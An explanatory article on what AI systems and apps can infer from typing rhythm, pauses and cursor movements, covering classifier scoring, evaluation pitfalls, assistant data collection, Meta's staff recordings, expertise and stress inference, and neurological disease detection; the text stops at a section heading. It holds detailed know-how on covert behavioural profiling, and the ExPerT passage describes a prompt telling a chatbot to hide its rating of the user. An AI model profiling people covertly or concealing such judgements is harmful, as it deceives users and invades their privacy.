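# What AI systems can infer about people from timing, typing and cursor movements

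## Signals in typing, pointing and pausing, and how inferences from them are scored

People who type, click and scroll leave a behavioural trace, a record of when each key went down and came up, where the pointer travelled, how long they waited and at what hours they were active. Researchers first used such traces to check identity. *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems* (Subash, Song and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 81 articles, dates the first automated system for recognising people by their typing rhythm to 1980. It also lists later attempts to estimate age, gender, education, tiredness, emotion and the severity of Parkinson's disease from the same kind of data. Several companies, including BioCatch and Plurilock, already sell identity checks that use typing and mouse movement.

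Suppose someone receives the message "Can we move the meeting to Thursday?" at 11.47 at night and replies "Yes, that works". A script on the page could also record that, before typing the reply, the person scrolled up to an earlier message, moved the pointer towards the calendar but stopped short, waited nine seconds before touching a key, then pressed two keys and deleted both characters. None of this takes special equipment. In *My Mouse, My Rules*, Leiva, Arapakis and Iordanou (2021) added a freely available script to copies of Google results pages. It logged the pointer's position every 150 milliseconds, along with clicks, scrolling and the part of the page involved. *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates*, a study of mood disorders, used a phone keyboard that stored when people typed but not what they typed. The application determines which of these signals, if any, reach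 an AI model that reads the message.

### Keys, pauses and pointer paths as numbers

Keystroke dynamics is the timing pattern of a person's typing, independent of the words. Two intervals make up most of it. Hold time runs from pressing a key to releasing it. Flight time runs from releasing one key to pressing the next. The word "that" in the reply might leave these timestamps, in milliseconds from the first press:

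| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time from previous key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 112 | 112 | none |
| h | 230 | 350 | 120 | 230 − 112 = 118 |
| a | 320 | 430 | 110 | 320 − 350 = −30 |
| t | 717 | 839 | 122 | 717 − 430 = 287 |

The flight time before "a" is negative because the typist pressed "a" while "h" was still down, which is common. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, timed 168,960 volunteers as they copied sentences on a web page. The mean hold time was 116 milliseconds, the mean interval from one press to the next was 239 milliseconds, and people pressed the next key before releasing the previous one in 25% of keystrokes. The timestamps in the table are invented, but they match all three figures.

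Timing terms are not always defined the same way. *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026) uses "flight" for four different intervals, including press to press and release to release, so anyone comparing flight times across papers has to check which interval each one used. Response latency, the time between a prompt, question or offer appearing and the person's reply, is similarly ambiguous. In the example, it is nine seconds if the clock stops at the first key press and longer if it stops when the message is sent.

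A cursor trace is the time-stamped path of a mouse or trackpad pointer. Subash and colleagues counted nearly 90 features that researchers compute from it. Speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) are calculated from successive positions and times. Curvature is how sharply the path bends. Straightness is the direct distance between the two ends of a movement divided by the length of the actual path, so a pointer that travels 500 pixels to reach a button 400 pixels away scores 0.8, and a perfectly straight movement scores 1. Researchers also measure the pause between the pointer stopping and the click. *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication* (2026) turns pointer paths into pictures for an image-recognition network. Showing speed as well as shape in the pictures generally improved the recognition of users.

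### Why timing carries information, and why one slow reply says little

Typing and pointing partly reflect a person's motor control. In the data of Dhakal and colleagues, the slowest tenth of typists took 481 milliseconds between key presses and the fastest tenth took 122, but the time they held each key differed by only about 25 milliseconds. Skill therefore shows much more in how quickly typists reach the next key than in how long they press it. Leiva and colleagues cite earlier work in which older people moved the pointer more slowly than younger people, with more small sub-movements and more errors.

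Longer pauses in typing reflect planning. According to *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026), people who are composing text type in bursts of about a clause, with 100 to 200 milliseconds between keys, and stop for one to five seconds where a new idea begins. Condrey, who works at the company Writerslogic, correlated the complexity of each piece of text with the pause before it. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.55 when people composed and below 0.15 when they copied, though one of the datasets behind the higher range has only ten writers. Habit shows up in smaller timing differences between keys. The roughly 350 typists in *EntropyTyping Draft* copied English text and slowed down at the first letter of a word and again in the middle, where the next letter is hardest to predict. On a page of search results, the pointer tends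 to sit near where a person is looking, so its path can indicate attention as a rough, inexpensive substitute for an eye tracker.

Different causes can produce the same delay. A nine-second delay before the reply "Yes, that works" may reflect reluctance, but the person may also have been checking a calendar, answering the door, or typing on a borrowed laptop with an unfamiliar layout. If the server, rather than the page itself, measures the delay, a bad connection also lengthens it.

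Survey researchers have long known that response times can have many causes. *Inferring Cognitive Abilities from Response Times to Web-Administered Survey Items* cites studies that used them to judge question quality, careless answering, fatigue and strength of attitude, and then uses more than 5 million response times to estimate cognitive ability. *Choice experiment selection of tourism destinations in a dual process theory framework* points out that practice, the closeness of the options, screen size and the need to scroll can also change response times. *Samply Stream API* measured how long people took to open a survey after a notification, and found that they were slower on weekdays than at weekends, in the morning than in the afternoon, and with each further day of the study. *Randomized comparative study of child and caregiver responses to three software functions* reports that some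 people took long breaks during a questionnaire, but they could not be identified from their completion times.

Even the direction of an effect can vary. In *Crouching Task, Hidden State*, Touati and Fekete (2026) analysed an arithmetic stress test in which people answered faster and less accurately as the problems got harder, partly because the test itself sped up. *Online Behavioral Digital Phenotyping for Depression*, a review, includes one study that linked longer delays between keys to worse depression scores and another that linked shorter delays, very weakly, to distress (a correlation of −0.07). A single slow reply is therefore poor evidence of any particular cause. Comparing many replies from one person with that person's usual pace removes the effect of constant causes, such as being a slow typist, but not of temporary ones, such as the doorbell ringing.

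### Training a classifier and scoring it

The programs that turn traces into judgements are mostly classifiers. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) describes how they are usually built. Researchers collect traces from people for whom they already know the answer, and attach that answer as a label, such as "healthy". They reduce each trace to a row of features, for instance mean hold time and top pointer speed. An algorithm then adjusts the classifier's parameters until its outputs fit the labels, and the researchers test the classifier on traces they kept out of training.

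Leiva and colleagues followed these steps with 1,467 people, each of whom chose an item from one page of search results and then stated their age group and gender. The researchers trained their classifiers on nine tenths of the sample and tested them on the rest. A conventional classifier using 52 hand-designed features barely beat guessing on age and did no better than guessing on gender. A small neural network using the raw positions and times did better, with AUCs of 0.71 for separating people aged 18 to 35 from those aged 36 to 66 and 0.65 for separating men from women. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random person with the trait above a random person without it, so the network would correctly order a random younger and older person about 71% of the time. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

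Accuracy alone can make a classifier look better than it is. In the same test, always answering "male" was right for the 59% of people who were men. The network was right for 65%, or about eight more people in a test set of about 147.

A score becomes a verdict only when somebody picks a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of people with a trait whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and usually costs specificity, whereas AUC sums up performance across all cut-offs. None of these figures answers what a flagged person would want to know, which is how likely it is that the flag is right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the trait. It depends on the base rate, meaning how common the trait is in the population that takes the test:

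positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

When a trait is rare, even a small error rate among the many people without it can produce more false flags than true ones, a common problem in disease screening. A positive predictive value from a study with equal numbers of patients and healthy volunteers therefore does not apply to the general public.

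### Why the test needs new people and new devices

Test traces must come from people whose data was not used in training. Saeb and colleagues show why with four imaginary walkers. Two are healthy and walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second; two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed does not separate the groups, and a classifier that has to judge a walker missing from its training data is right about half the time. If ten recordings of each walker are pooled and shuffled before being split into training and test data, accuracy rises to 100%. The classifier can then recognise each person by speed, such as the healthy one who walks at 0.4 metres per second, and give the diagnosis attached to that person's training recordings.

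Testing a model on the same people it was trained on can make its inferences from typing look more accurate than they are, because typing patterns differ from person to person. In *ExPerT* (2026), a study of adapting chatbot answers to users' expertise, every participant typed the same paragraph, yet every timing feature examined differed significantly between people. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that predicted clinical outcomes from phones and wearable sensors, and found that 45% had used the same people for training and testing. Those papers reported a median error of 5.6%, compared with 13% in the papers that kept people separate. The two groups of papers studied different problems, so this mistake need not explain the whole gap. But when Saeb and colleagues tried both methods on a single dataset of 30 people, the error was about 2% when the same people appeared in training and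 testing, and 7 to 9% when they were kept separate. Leiva and colleagues suspect that the same mistake inflated earlier claims about inferring gender from mouse movement.

Even when a classifier is tested on new people, its average accuracy can hide large differences between them. *Volatile Organic Compounds for Stress Detection*, which used heart, skin and gas sensors instead of a keyboard, reports that accuracy fell by 12 percentage points to 65% on unseen people, and ranged from 39% for one of the 24 participants to 94% for another. Testing on new people is also not a complete safeguard. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* warns that if developers keep adjusting a classifier after looking at its test results, the test data indirectly shape it. It suggests using large datasets with a test portion set aside from the start, or running a replication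 that the researchers register in advance.

Information about devices can leak into a classifier's results, just as information about individual people can. Subash and colleagues note that screen resolution, pointer sensitivity and the type of mouse alter a cursor trace so much that speed and acceleration become poor measures for comparing users. Keyboards also add timing errors. The USB standard allows 10 milliseconds between reports to the computer, while typists' average hold times have a standard deviation of only 24 milliseconds. If the patients in a study typed on a clinic's laptops and the healthy volunteers typed at home, a classifier could score well by recognising the clinic's laptops.

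### States, traits and identities

A fair test of a classifier depends on its purpose. Lasting traits, such as age or a chronic disease, differ between people, so a classifier for them needs to be tested on people whose data it wasn't trained on. A passing state, such as stress or tiredness, varies within one person, so the useful comparison is with the same person at other times, and it is legitimate to train on someone's earlier traces to judge their later ones. This also tends to work better. In *ExPerT*, models that used examples from the same user consistently beat models trained across users. Recognising an individual, which researchers call behavioural biometrics, depends on the same personal quirks that spoil a test for disease. One trace can serve several of these purposes. *Behavioral Intruder Detection Based on Browsing Patterns* describes an experiment in which mouse movement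 depended on both the user's identity and their emotional state, and the researchers could process the two separately.

States are the hardest of these to label. People can state their age on a form, but a form can't establish how stressed they were at a given moment. Researchers usually label states by the condition they imposed, so every trace from the hard task counts as "stressed". Touati and Fekete tested this approach on 861 recordings from brain, heart, skin, face and eye sensors. Eye tracking made their classifier much better at identifying which part of the session a person was in, and a version that used gaze alone did about as well as the full one. But gaze data did not generally bring the output closer to how people were performing within each condition. People look at different parts of the screen in different tasks, so the classifier could recognise the task without measuring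 stress. Any keyboard or mouse study that labels states by condition has the same problem. *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress* also found that only people's own reports predicted whether they were in the stressful condition, while mouse behaviour was weakly correlated with task performance (0.20).

Identity is easier to label because the experimenter knows who is using the computer. Subash and colleagues separate authentication, which checks one claimed identity, from identification, which searches a list of people. In *BEACON* (2026), a dataset of 28 people playing a computer game, the best classifiers picked the right player 63% of the time from mouse data and 36% from keyboard data. Random guessing would be right less than 4% of the time, but both rates are still well below what a login system needs.

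Recognition also gets less accurate with time. Subash and colleagues list practice, fatigue, emotion, injury, illness and ageing among the things that change how a person types and points. They say that few systems adapt to these changes, that none of those systems are for the mouse, and that nobody had properly measured the drift. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) have since measured it for typing over a short period, in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*. They had 85 people type 40 passwords every week for eight weeks, and tested four recognition methods on people whose data was not used in training. They scored each method by its equal error rate, which is the error at the cut-off where a system rejects the real user as often as it accepts an impostor. With samples from the same week, the rate ranged from 14.6% for the best method to 27.2%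 for the worst. Seven weeks later, it ranged from 25.5% to 37.1%. Participants changed keyboards partway through, when a COVID-19 lockdown sent them home, but this added only about half a percentage point. The two neural networks were trained on few people and with modest computing power, so larger systems may start from a lower error rate, but the rate rose for all four methods.

A login system can deal with drift by collecting fresh samples every few weeks. This works less well for health monitoring, because updating the baseline may hide the slow decline that the monitor is meant to detect. But if the baseline is old, ordinary practice or a new keyboard may look like a change in the person.

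## What an AI assistant can record and how it judges expertise and mental effort

An assistant can compare a person's typing with an earlier baseline only if some part of the system records the typing. "The assistant" can mean several different observers. In an ordinary chat, the language model that writes the answer receives the user's text once they press Send, sometimes with the time attached. The app or web page around the model can log every key event. An agent (a program that clicks and types on the user's behalf) or a browser extension may also see what is on the screen, and a voice model hears pauses. Suppose the person who replied "Yes, that works" at 11.47 at night had been writing to an assistant:

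| Observer | What it can receive |
|---|---|
| Language model in a text chat | The words "Yes, that works" and, if the app adds it, the time |
| App or web page | Every key press and release, including the two deleted characters, plus the nine-second wait and the pointer's path |
| Agent or browser extension | The content of open pages, and also keys, clicks and pointer movements if its developer wrote code to record them |
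| Voice model | If the person speaks the reply, the silence before it and any hesitation within it |

A text model receives only text, so it can judge a pause only if the app measures the pause and writes it into the prompt. Voice systems that first turn speech into a transcript can lose the pauses, but a model that processes the audio directly receives them along with the words. Even timestamps alone, collected over months, show when someone is active, and OpenAI uses this as one of the signals to predict the age of ChatGPT users.

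### What products collect

In its January 2025 privacy policy, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of a widely used chatbot, reserved the right to collect "keystroke patterns or rhythms". That phrase doesn't show whether the app stored timings for each key, why the company wanted them, or whether any language model received them. The purpose may have been security, since companies also use typing rhythm to check identity.

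Researchers can learn more by examining the data sent from the computer. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, audited ten of the most popular AI assistant extensions for Chrome, which had between 30,000 and 4 million installations each. An extension can insert code into every page a person visits. The researchers routed the browser's traffic through a program that decrypted it. They opened 20 websites with each assistant, asked it to summarise a page, and asked a follow-up question. Half of the sites required a login, including a university health portal and a messaging service.

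The audit found no background monitoring of scrolling, clicks or navigation. The assistants sent data when people used them, though a few also started automatically whenever someone typed a web search. They mostly sent content, and several extracted the full text of private pages, including medical records. One assistant, Merlin, also sent the finished entries from forms, including a social security number on a US tax refund page, but no record of how people typed them.

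Timing data was sparser. Most of the assistants attached a timestamp to queries, and one, TinaMind, wrote the date, time and time zone into the prompt, so the language model received them too. Two others, Harpa and MaxAI, reported events to Mixpanel, an analytics company. The paper lists these events as page views, questions to the chatbot and commands. It notes that Mixpanel also offers "session replay", which can record everything a user does on the screen, including cursor movements. *Big Help or Big Brother?*, a summary on UC Davis' website, describes Mixpanel as making such recordings. The audit found a way for cursor traces to leave the browser but didn't show that any did.

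Vekaria and colleagues also tested whether the assistants build profiles. They posed as a rich millennial man from southern California who liked horse riding, then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether he was rich. When the researchers had typed these facts into a search or a chat, four assistants answered yes on all five traits: location, age, gender, wealth and interests. When the researchers only scrolled and clicked through ten relevant pages, two of those four picked up nothing. The other two, Sider and Monica, answered yes on age and interests, but they had given the same two answers in a control test in which the researchers revealed nothing. The researchers deleted their history between tests but could not rule out that a company's servers had kept some of it. Two other assistants, MaxAI and Merlin, picked up one or two traits from browsing alone. The profiles came from what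 the researchers wrote and read, and nothing in the audit suggests that any assistant used their typing or pointer movements. The researchers tested versions available in early 2025.

### Meta's recordings of its own staff

Developing AI agents gives companies a new reason to record how people use computers. In April 2026, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers that captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of the screen. Citing a Reuters report on an internal memo, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the programme covered a set list of work apps and websites. Meta wanted to improve its models at basic actions they performed badly, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

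Meta said it would protect sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, the list of approved sites included Gmail, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop. Platformer added that privacy law and worker protections kept the programme out of Europe.

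More than 1,500 people signed a staff petition against Meta's recording of employees' keystrokes. By early June, Meta had told employees that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Later that month Meta paused the whole programme because it had let the entire company see sensitive data, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended.

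Meta said its aim was to teach models how people operate a computer, which is different from judging the people. None of these articles describes Meta inferring anything about an employee's abilities or state of mind. But a developer who wanted a model to connect hesitation with what was on the screen would need much the same recordings, and they would have to include precise times.

### How ExPerT rates a user's expertise

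*ExPerT*, the 2026 study of adapting chatbot answers to users' expertise, shows how data about typing can be passed to a language model. In a laboratory, 40 university students each used a chatbot to research one topic in chemistry, one in computer science and one in business. They typed 1,270 queries in total, with copy and paste switched off. Before sending each query, they rated their familiarity with its topic on a five-point scale from novice to expert.

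The chat page logs each key press and release with a timestamp. From these it calculates the hold time and four intervals between neighbouring keys, including the flight time. It then groups the keys into words and takes the mean and standard deviation of each of the five timings, which makes ten numbers per word. The number of backspaces and the typing speed bring the total to 12. The system also keeps a separate group for keys that the person typed and deleted before the first character of the final query.

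One participant typed "Explain the symmetry elements of molecules." For the word "the", the average time between key presses was 132 milliseconds, with no backspaces. For "Explain", it was 4,109 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 21,507 and seven backspaces. A standard deviation five times the mean suggests one very long pause. The person may have been thinking about chemistry or reading the printed task sheet.

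The 12 numbers for each word go as plain text into a prompt for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. The prompt also contains the query, definitions of the timings, and ten other queries by the same person with that person's own ratings. Its instructions are to start from the person's usual level and normally move no more than one step up or down. Hesitation or corrections on technical terms can lower the rating, but smooth typing can't raise it by itself. The model returns a level and a short reason.

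A second prompt gives the chatbot that level and describes what such a user needs, which is simple, concrete explanations for a novice and dense, rigorous ones for an expert. It also tells the chatbot never to mention the user's expertise in the answer. The researchers added that instruction so that participants could not tell which answers were adapted. In a product, it would also keep users from learning how the system had rated them.

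The researchers scored the ratings by mean absolute error, the average number of steps between the model's rating and the person's own:

| Method | Mean error |
|---|---|
| Strongest earlier method | 1.162 |
| Always guessing "novice" | 0.947 |
| Typing only | 0.790 |
| Text only | 0.488 |
| Text and typing | 0.398 |

The paper's headline figure is a 65.7% reduction in error, from 1.162 to 0.398. That comparison flatters the method. The row for always guessing "novice" is not in the paper but follows from the ratings it reports: 651 novice, 245 beginner, 209 intermediate, 120 proficient and 45 expert. Someone who always guesses "novice" is off by nothing on the first group, by one step on the second, and so on:

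(651 × 0 + 245 × 1 + 209 × 2 + 120 × 3 + 45 × 4) ÷ 1,270 = 1,203 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 0.95

So a guess that ignores the user would have had a lower error than the strongest earlier method, which inferred expertise from a person's past conversations with an older and smaller language model. Three conventional classifiers that the researchers trained on the same text and timings had errors of 0.865, 0.902 and 1.026, which are also close to the error of that guess.

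Adding typing data to the text cut the error from 0.488 to 0.398, or by about 18%, as the last two rows of the table show. Some of this improvement may come from better instructions rather than the typing data. The combined prompt included instructions to start from the person's usual level and make small adjustments, while the text-only prompt included only instructions to compare the query with the examples and choose a level.

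With typing data alone, the model had an error of 0.790, which was better than always guessing "novice", but it was also given the same person's ratings of ten other queries. *ExPerT* doesn't report the error from simply repeating the person's usual rating, so it's unclear how much the typing data helped. The model's ratings would be less accurate for a new user with no rated queries.

The researchers attribute this to experts typing technical terms quickly and evenly while novices stumble over them. On average, people in the study typed faster and more steadily when they rated themselves higher. But knowing where in a query someone hesitated helped very little. The error was 0.410 with a single timing summary for the whole query and 0.398 with word-by-word summaries. With the raw timing of every key, it was 0.483, hardly better than with no typing data at all. The language model apparently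 used a rough measure of fluency but not the fine detail.

Typing data can help a model judge expertise, but it can also mislead. A self-rated expert asked the chatbot to explain everything it knew about two scheduling methods used in operating systems. From the text alone, the model chose "novice" because the request was so broad. With the typing data added, it chose "expert", partly because the typing was fluent and partly because an earlier, similar query by the same person carried an expert rating. A self-rated beginner typed a chemistry question just as fluently, and from the typing alone the model chose "proficient". The model's ratings were also much less reliable for rare groups. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts.

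In the main study, average satisfaction with the answers rose from 3.71 to 4.36 out of 5, but those answers used the expertise level people had reported themselves, not the one the system inferred. The researchers later asked 16 of the participants to rate new answers to their old queries. Answers without any expertise information averaged 3.59, compared with 3.98 for answers using the inferred level and 4.01 for those using the self-reported level. The last two scores did not differ significantly, so the inferred level was useful, but asking people for their level worked about as well. The follow-up had no answers based on text-only inference, so it can't show whether the typing data made anyone more satisfied.

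Self-ratings are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, although they tracked scores on a nine-question quiz after the tasks. In chemistry, people who rated themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3, compared with 5.1 for novices. Few people were in the higher groups. Everyone typed on a laboratory computer, so the study did not test how well the method works with different keyboards.

### Writing stages and copied text

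An assistant could also try to work out what a person is doing at the moment. In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from Sony, built a writing tool that guesses which stage of writing a person has reached and offers help to match. They used Linda Flower and John Hayes's well-known model of writing, which has six stages: setting goals, generating ideas, organising them, putting them into words, evaluating the text and revising it.

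To provide labels for the stages of writing, 16 engineers wrote short stories in Japanese for 40 minutes. The editor logged keystrokes, mouse use, cursor position and text. After ten seconds without activity, it prompted writers to report whether they were stuck, and those who were could pick the stage they were in. This produced 152 reports. Some behaviour differed clearly between stages. The median pause before a report was 76 seconds for goal setting and 12 seconds for evaluation, and people scrolled and moved the cursor most when revising.

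The researchers then gave a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the story so far and a written description of recent activity, such as whether the writing speed was relatively high. The model named the right stage 54% of the time, compared with 47% when it had only the story and 45% for a conventional classifier that used only the log. Always guessing "generating" would have been right almost as often as the best method, because the paper's averages for each stage imply that 81 of the 152 reports, or 53%, had that label.

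The log did help with the less common stages. On a version of the F1 score that counts every stage equally, the model scored 0.30 with the log and 0.21 without it, while always guessing "generating" would score about 0.12. But the prompt also included hints about how people behave in each stage, which the researchers had drawn from the same 152 reports they used for the test, so the result would probably be worse on new writers.

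In the finished tool, the software makes a new guess every 30 seconds and passes it to the assistant in a message the writer does not see. Ten people tried the tool with and without the activity log. They opened 20.5% of the inline suggestions with the log and 7.4% without it, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing three measures (p = 0.094). Most participants did not notice any difference between the two versions.

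Telling composed text from copied text is easier, because copying removes most of the planning. Condrey's work links the complexity of a text to the pauses before it. Condrey tested a classifier on typing logs from 4,971 people writing essays, using seven features that included how varied the intervals between keys were, how much each interval resembled the previous one, and how often the writer paused. On writers whose data was not used in training, the classifier distinguished genuine logs from fake ones with an AUC of 0.83.

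The fakes in that test were pasted text and three kinds of imitated timing, not recordings of the same writers copying something out. The evidence that copying weakens the link between pauses and complexity comes from different people doing different tasks, and Condrey lists a study of the same people composing and copying as future work. Condrey also warns that people who type with two fingers or write in a second language may pause for reasons unrelated to composing. Condrey's employer has an obvious interest in the method, which is meant to verify authorship. A chatbot's app could use similar features to guess whether a user wrote a question or retyped it.

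### Stress and mental effort

An assistant that could tell when a person was struggling might offer help or shorten its answers, but its developers would first need a clear definition of struggling. People's own reports don't provide one. In *ExPerT*, novices rated the mental demand of their tasks at 11.6 out of 20, while people who called themselves proficient or expert rated it at 6.2. But in the same survey, novices rated how hard they had to work at 12.2, lower than the more expert group's 13.8. A classifier for "mental effort" could learn opposite patterns depending on which rating its developers used as the label.

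In that study, the people who knew least also found the tasks most demanding, so slow typing on a technical term may reflect missing knowledge, a heavy mental load or both. The timings can't show which. *ExPerT* mentions fatigue and an unfamiliar keyboard as other possible causes.

Pauses are also an unclear sign that someone is stuck. The tool built by Yoshida and colleagues offers help after 20 seconds without typing, and some users found the help badly timed or meddlesome. The researchers point out that writers may be thinking productively when they pause and struggling when they type quickly. A tool meant to detect strain can also add to it, because even the unobtrusive red dots that announced new suggestions made some people feel under time pressure.

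According to Condrey, stress, fatigue and anxiety lengthen the intervals between keystrokes regardless of how difficult the text is. Condrey supports this claim with a study of deceptive reviews and essays, which is indirect evidence about stress, and treats the effect as noise that makes composition harder to detect. If the claim is right, an assistant can't tell from slower typing whether a user is tense or has a hard question.

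Mouse data did not predict who was in the stressful condition in *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress*. An assistant would also have trouble telling the effects of stress from those of the task, as Touati and Fekete did with eye tracking, because even a calm person moves the pointer differently when editing a spreadsheet than when reading an article. The EU's restrictions on emotion recognition at work could also apply to an employer who used a stress classifier on staff.

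Even with months of data on a person's usual pace, a tool would still need information about what the person was working on and how they felt at the time. People may also behave differently while being monitored. Yoshida and colleagues warn that people may change how they write if they know or suspect that software is inferring their thoughts, though their study did not measure this.

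## Neurological disease, cognitive decline and disability

Disease is easier to label than stress or mental effort, because a neurologist can examine someone and reach a diagnosis. Some diseases also change how people move. In Parkinson's disease, the loss of brain cells that produce dopamine makes movements slow and stiff and often causes a tremor. Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, a milder decline that often comes before Alzheimer's, affect memory, language and planning, all of which people use when they type. For more than a decade, researchers have tested whether ordinary computer use can reveal these illnesses, ideally before a doctor would notice.

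### How Parkinson's disease changes typing and pointing

Much of the work on typing focuses on hold time. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson’s disease*, Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues (2016) argued that people can't consciously control a movement that lasts about 100 milliseconds, and that hold time depends little on skill. They observed that people who hunted for each key held it for about as long as touch typists did. In Parkinson's disease, slowness stops the fingers from lifting off the keys consistently, so hold times become uneven. The person who typed "that" in the earlier example held the four keys for 112, 120, 110 and 122 milliseconds. Someone with Parkinson's might hold them for 112, 171, 118 and 149. These figures are invented, and a real difference would show up only over many more keystrokes.

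*Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline* (Alfalahi, Khandoker and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 studies and reported that patients also take longer to move from key to key, and that these gaps, called flight times, vary more. Tremor is harder to detect in typing than stiffness or slowness. This may be because the typical Parkinson's tremor, as *High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* (Adams, 2017) notes, occurs at rest and fades when the person moves. The disease also tends to start on one side of the body, so Adams compared the timing of left-hand and right-hand keys.

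Mouse data can reveal more about a movement than keystroke data, because the computer records the pointer's whole path. In *Computer mouse use captures ataxia and parkinsonism, enabling accurate measurement and detection* (2019), Gajos, Reinecke and colleagues had people move a pointer to a series of targets and click on them. The participants included 46 people with parkinsonism (Parkinson's disease or a condition with similar symptoms) and 95 with ataxia, a loss of coordination. Both groups moved more slowly than healthy people of the same age, paused for longer and held the mouse button down longer. People with ataxia also changed direction more often, strayed from the direct route and slipped out of the target and back in. People with parkinsonism had a lower top speed and acceleration.

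A classifier correctly identified 42 of the 46 people with parkinsonism and all 29 healthy volunteers. But the volunteers were much younger, with an average age of 26 compared with 66 for the people with parkinsonism. The researchers adjusted for age using results from 229,017 people who took the test online, but warned that age may still have inflated the results. With only 29 volunteers, even a classifier that wrongly flags one healthy person in ten would sometimes flag none of them.

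### Pauses, corrections and mood

Cognitive decline has less distinctive signs. According to Alfalahi and colleagues, people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia type more slowly and less evenly than healthy people of the same age. One of the studies they reviewed used typing speed and the frequency of pauses to tell 20 patients from 24 healthy people. Others also analysed the text itself, because people with mild cognitive impairment tend to use more verbs and pronouns and fewer nouns. These studies are often tiny, and so are some newer ones. Shen, Benge and colleagues (*Passive Smartphone Sensing Reveals Gait and Typing Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment*, 2026) analysed six months of everyday phone use and found more variable hold times in older people with cognitive impairment or dementia, but only four of their 21 participants had either condition.

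Corrections are difficult to interpret because frequent use of the backspace key can be a good sign in one illness and a bad sign in another. *A Review on Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics as a Digital Biomarker* (Nguyen, Leow and Ajilore, 2023) describes a study of multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. People who used backspace more had better cognitive function and milder symptoms, perhaps because they were better at noticing their mistakes. In bipolar disorder, Alfalahi and colleagues link frequent use of backspace to mania, when people find it harder to stop themselves making errors.

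Slower typing accompanies multiple sclerosis, depression, Parkinson's disease and mild cognitive impairment, so it can't show which of them a person has. The review *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* describes a study of 102 people with the disease and 24 healthy people. Most measures of typing speed and timing differed between the two groups, but they correlated only weakly to moderately with clinical tests of disability, thinking and dexterity.

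Much of the research on mood uses BiAffect, a phone app that records how people type without storing the text. Alfalahi and colleagues' review describes a study in which nine people with bipolar disorder used it for eight weeks. Their typing and their phones' movements helped to predict doctors' ratings of depression and mania. Depressed people relied more on autocorrect, which may reflect poor concentration. In a second BiAffect study, of 18 people, unstable mood and unstable typing predicted worsening symptoms, and a week of data was enough to make the prediction. The review's pooled AUC for psychiatric conditions was 0.90, but it came from no more than four classifiers. *Keying Into Cognition* uses phone typing to estimate how quickly and flexibly people with mood disorders think. Including the regularity of their typing over the day improved the estimates.

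### Finding patients in search logs

Researchers who work with a clinic can get a diagnosis for every participant, whereas a search company has data on far more people but usually no medical records. *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) therefore identified patients by what they typed into the search box. The study used 18 months of Bing records covering 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's disease. It counted 703 of them as patients because they had also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons" and no other evidence suggested that the search was for a parent or spouse. It counted everyone else as not having the disease.

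For each person, the researchers calculated how often they repeated a search, how often they searched for symptoms, and how they scrolled and moved the pointer. They defined a tremor as the pointer shaking back and forth by up to 20 pixels. They also included age and gender, which Bing had inferred with its classifiers. The most informative features were the time between repeated searches and the share of searches that were repeats, followed by the number and frequency of tremors. Repeating a search may be a sign of poor memory, but someone who has just received a diagnosis also has good reason to look it up repeatedly.

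The classifier had an AUC of 0.94 with 18 months of records, 0.86 with 12 months and 0.82 with six. A preliminary test on Alzheimer's disease gave an AUC of 0.91. The researchers also tried to distinguish people with Parkinson's from people with essential tremor, which doctors can confuse with Parkinson's. The AUC was 0.92, and it fell most when they removed the features based on scrolling and pointer movement, so the movements contributed information that the words did not.

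These scores measure how well the classifier found people who typed a particular kind of sentence, not how well it found people with Parkinson's. About 0.3% of the general population has the disease. At that rate, some 94,000 of the 31.3 million searchers would have had it, and the study would have counted nearly all of them as healthy. The classifier also had access to searches people made after their diagnosis, and White and colleagues say it probably recognised existing illness rather than forecast it.

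### Why results from typing vary so much

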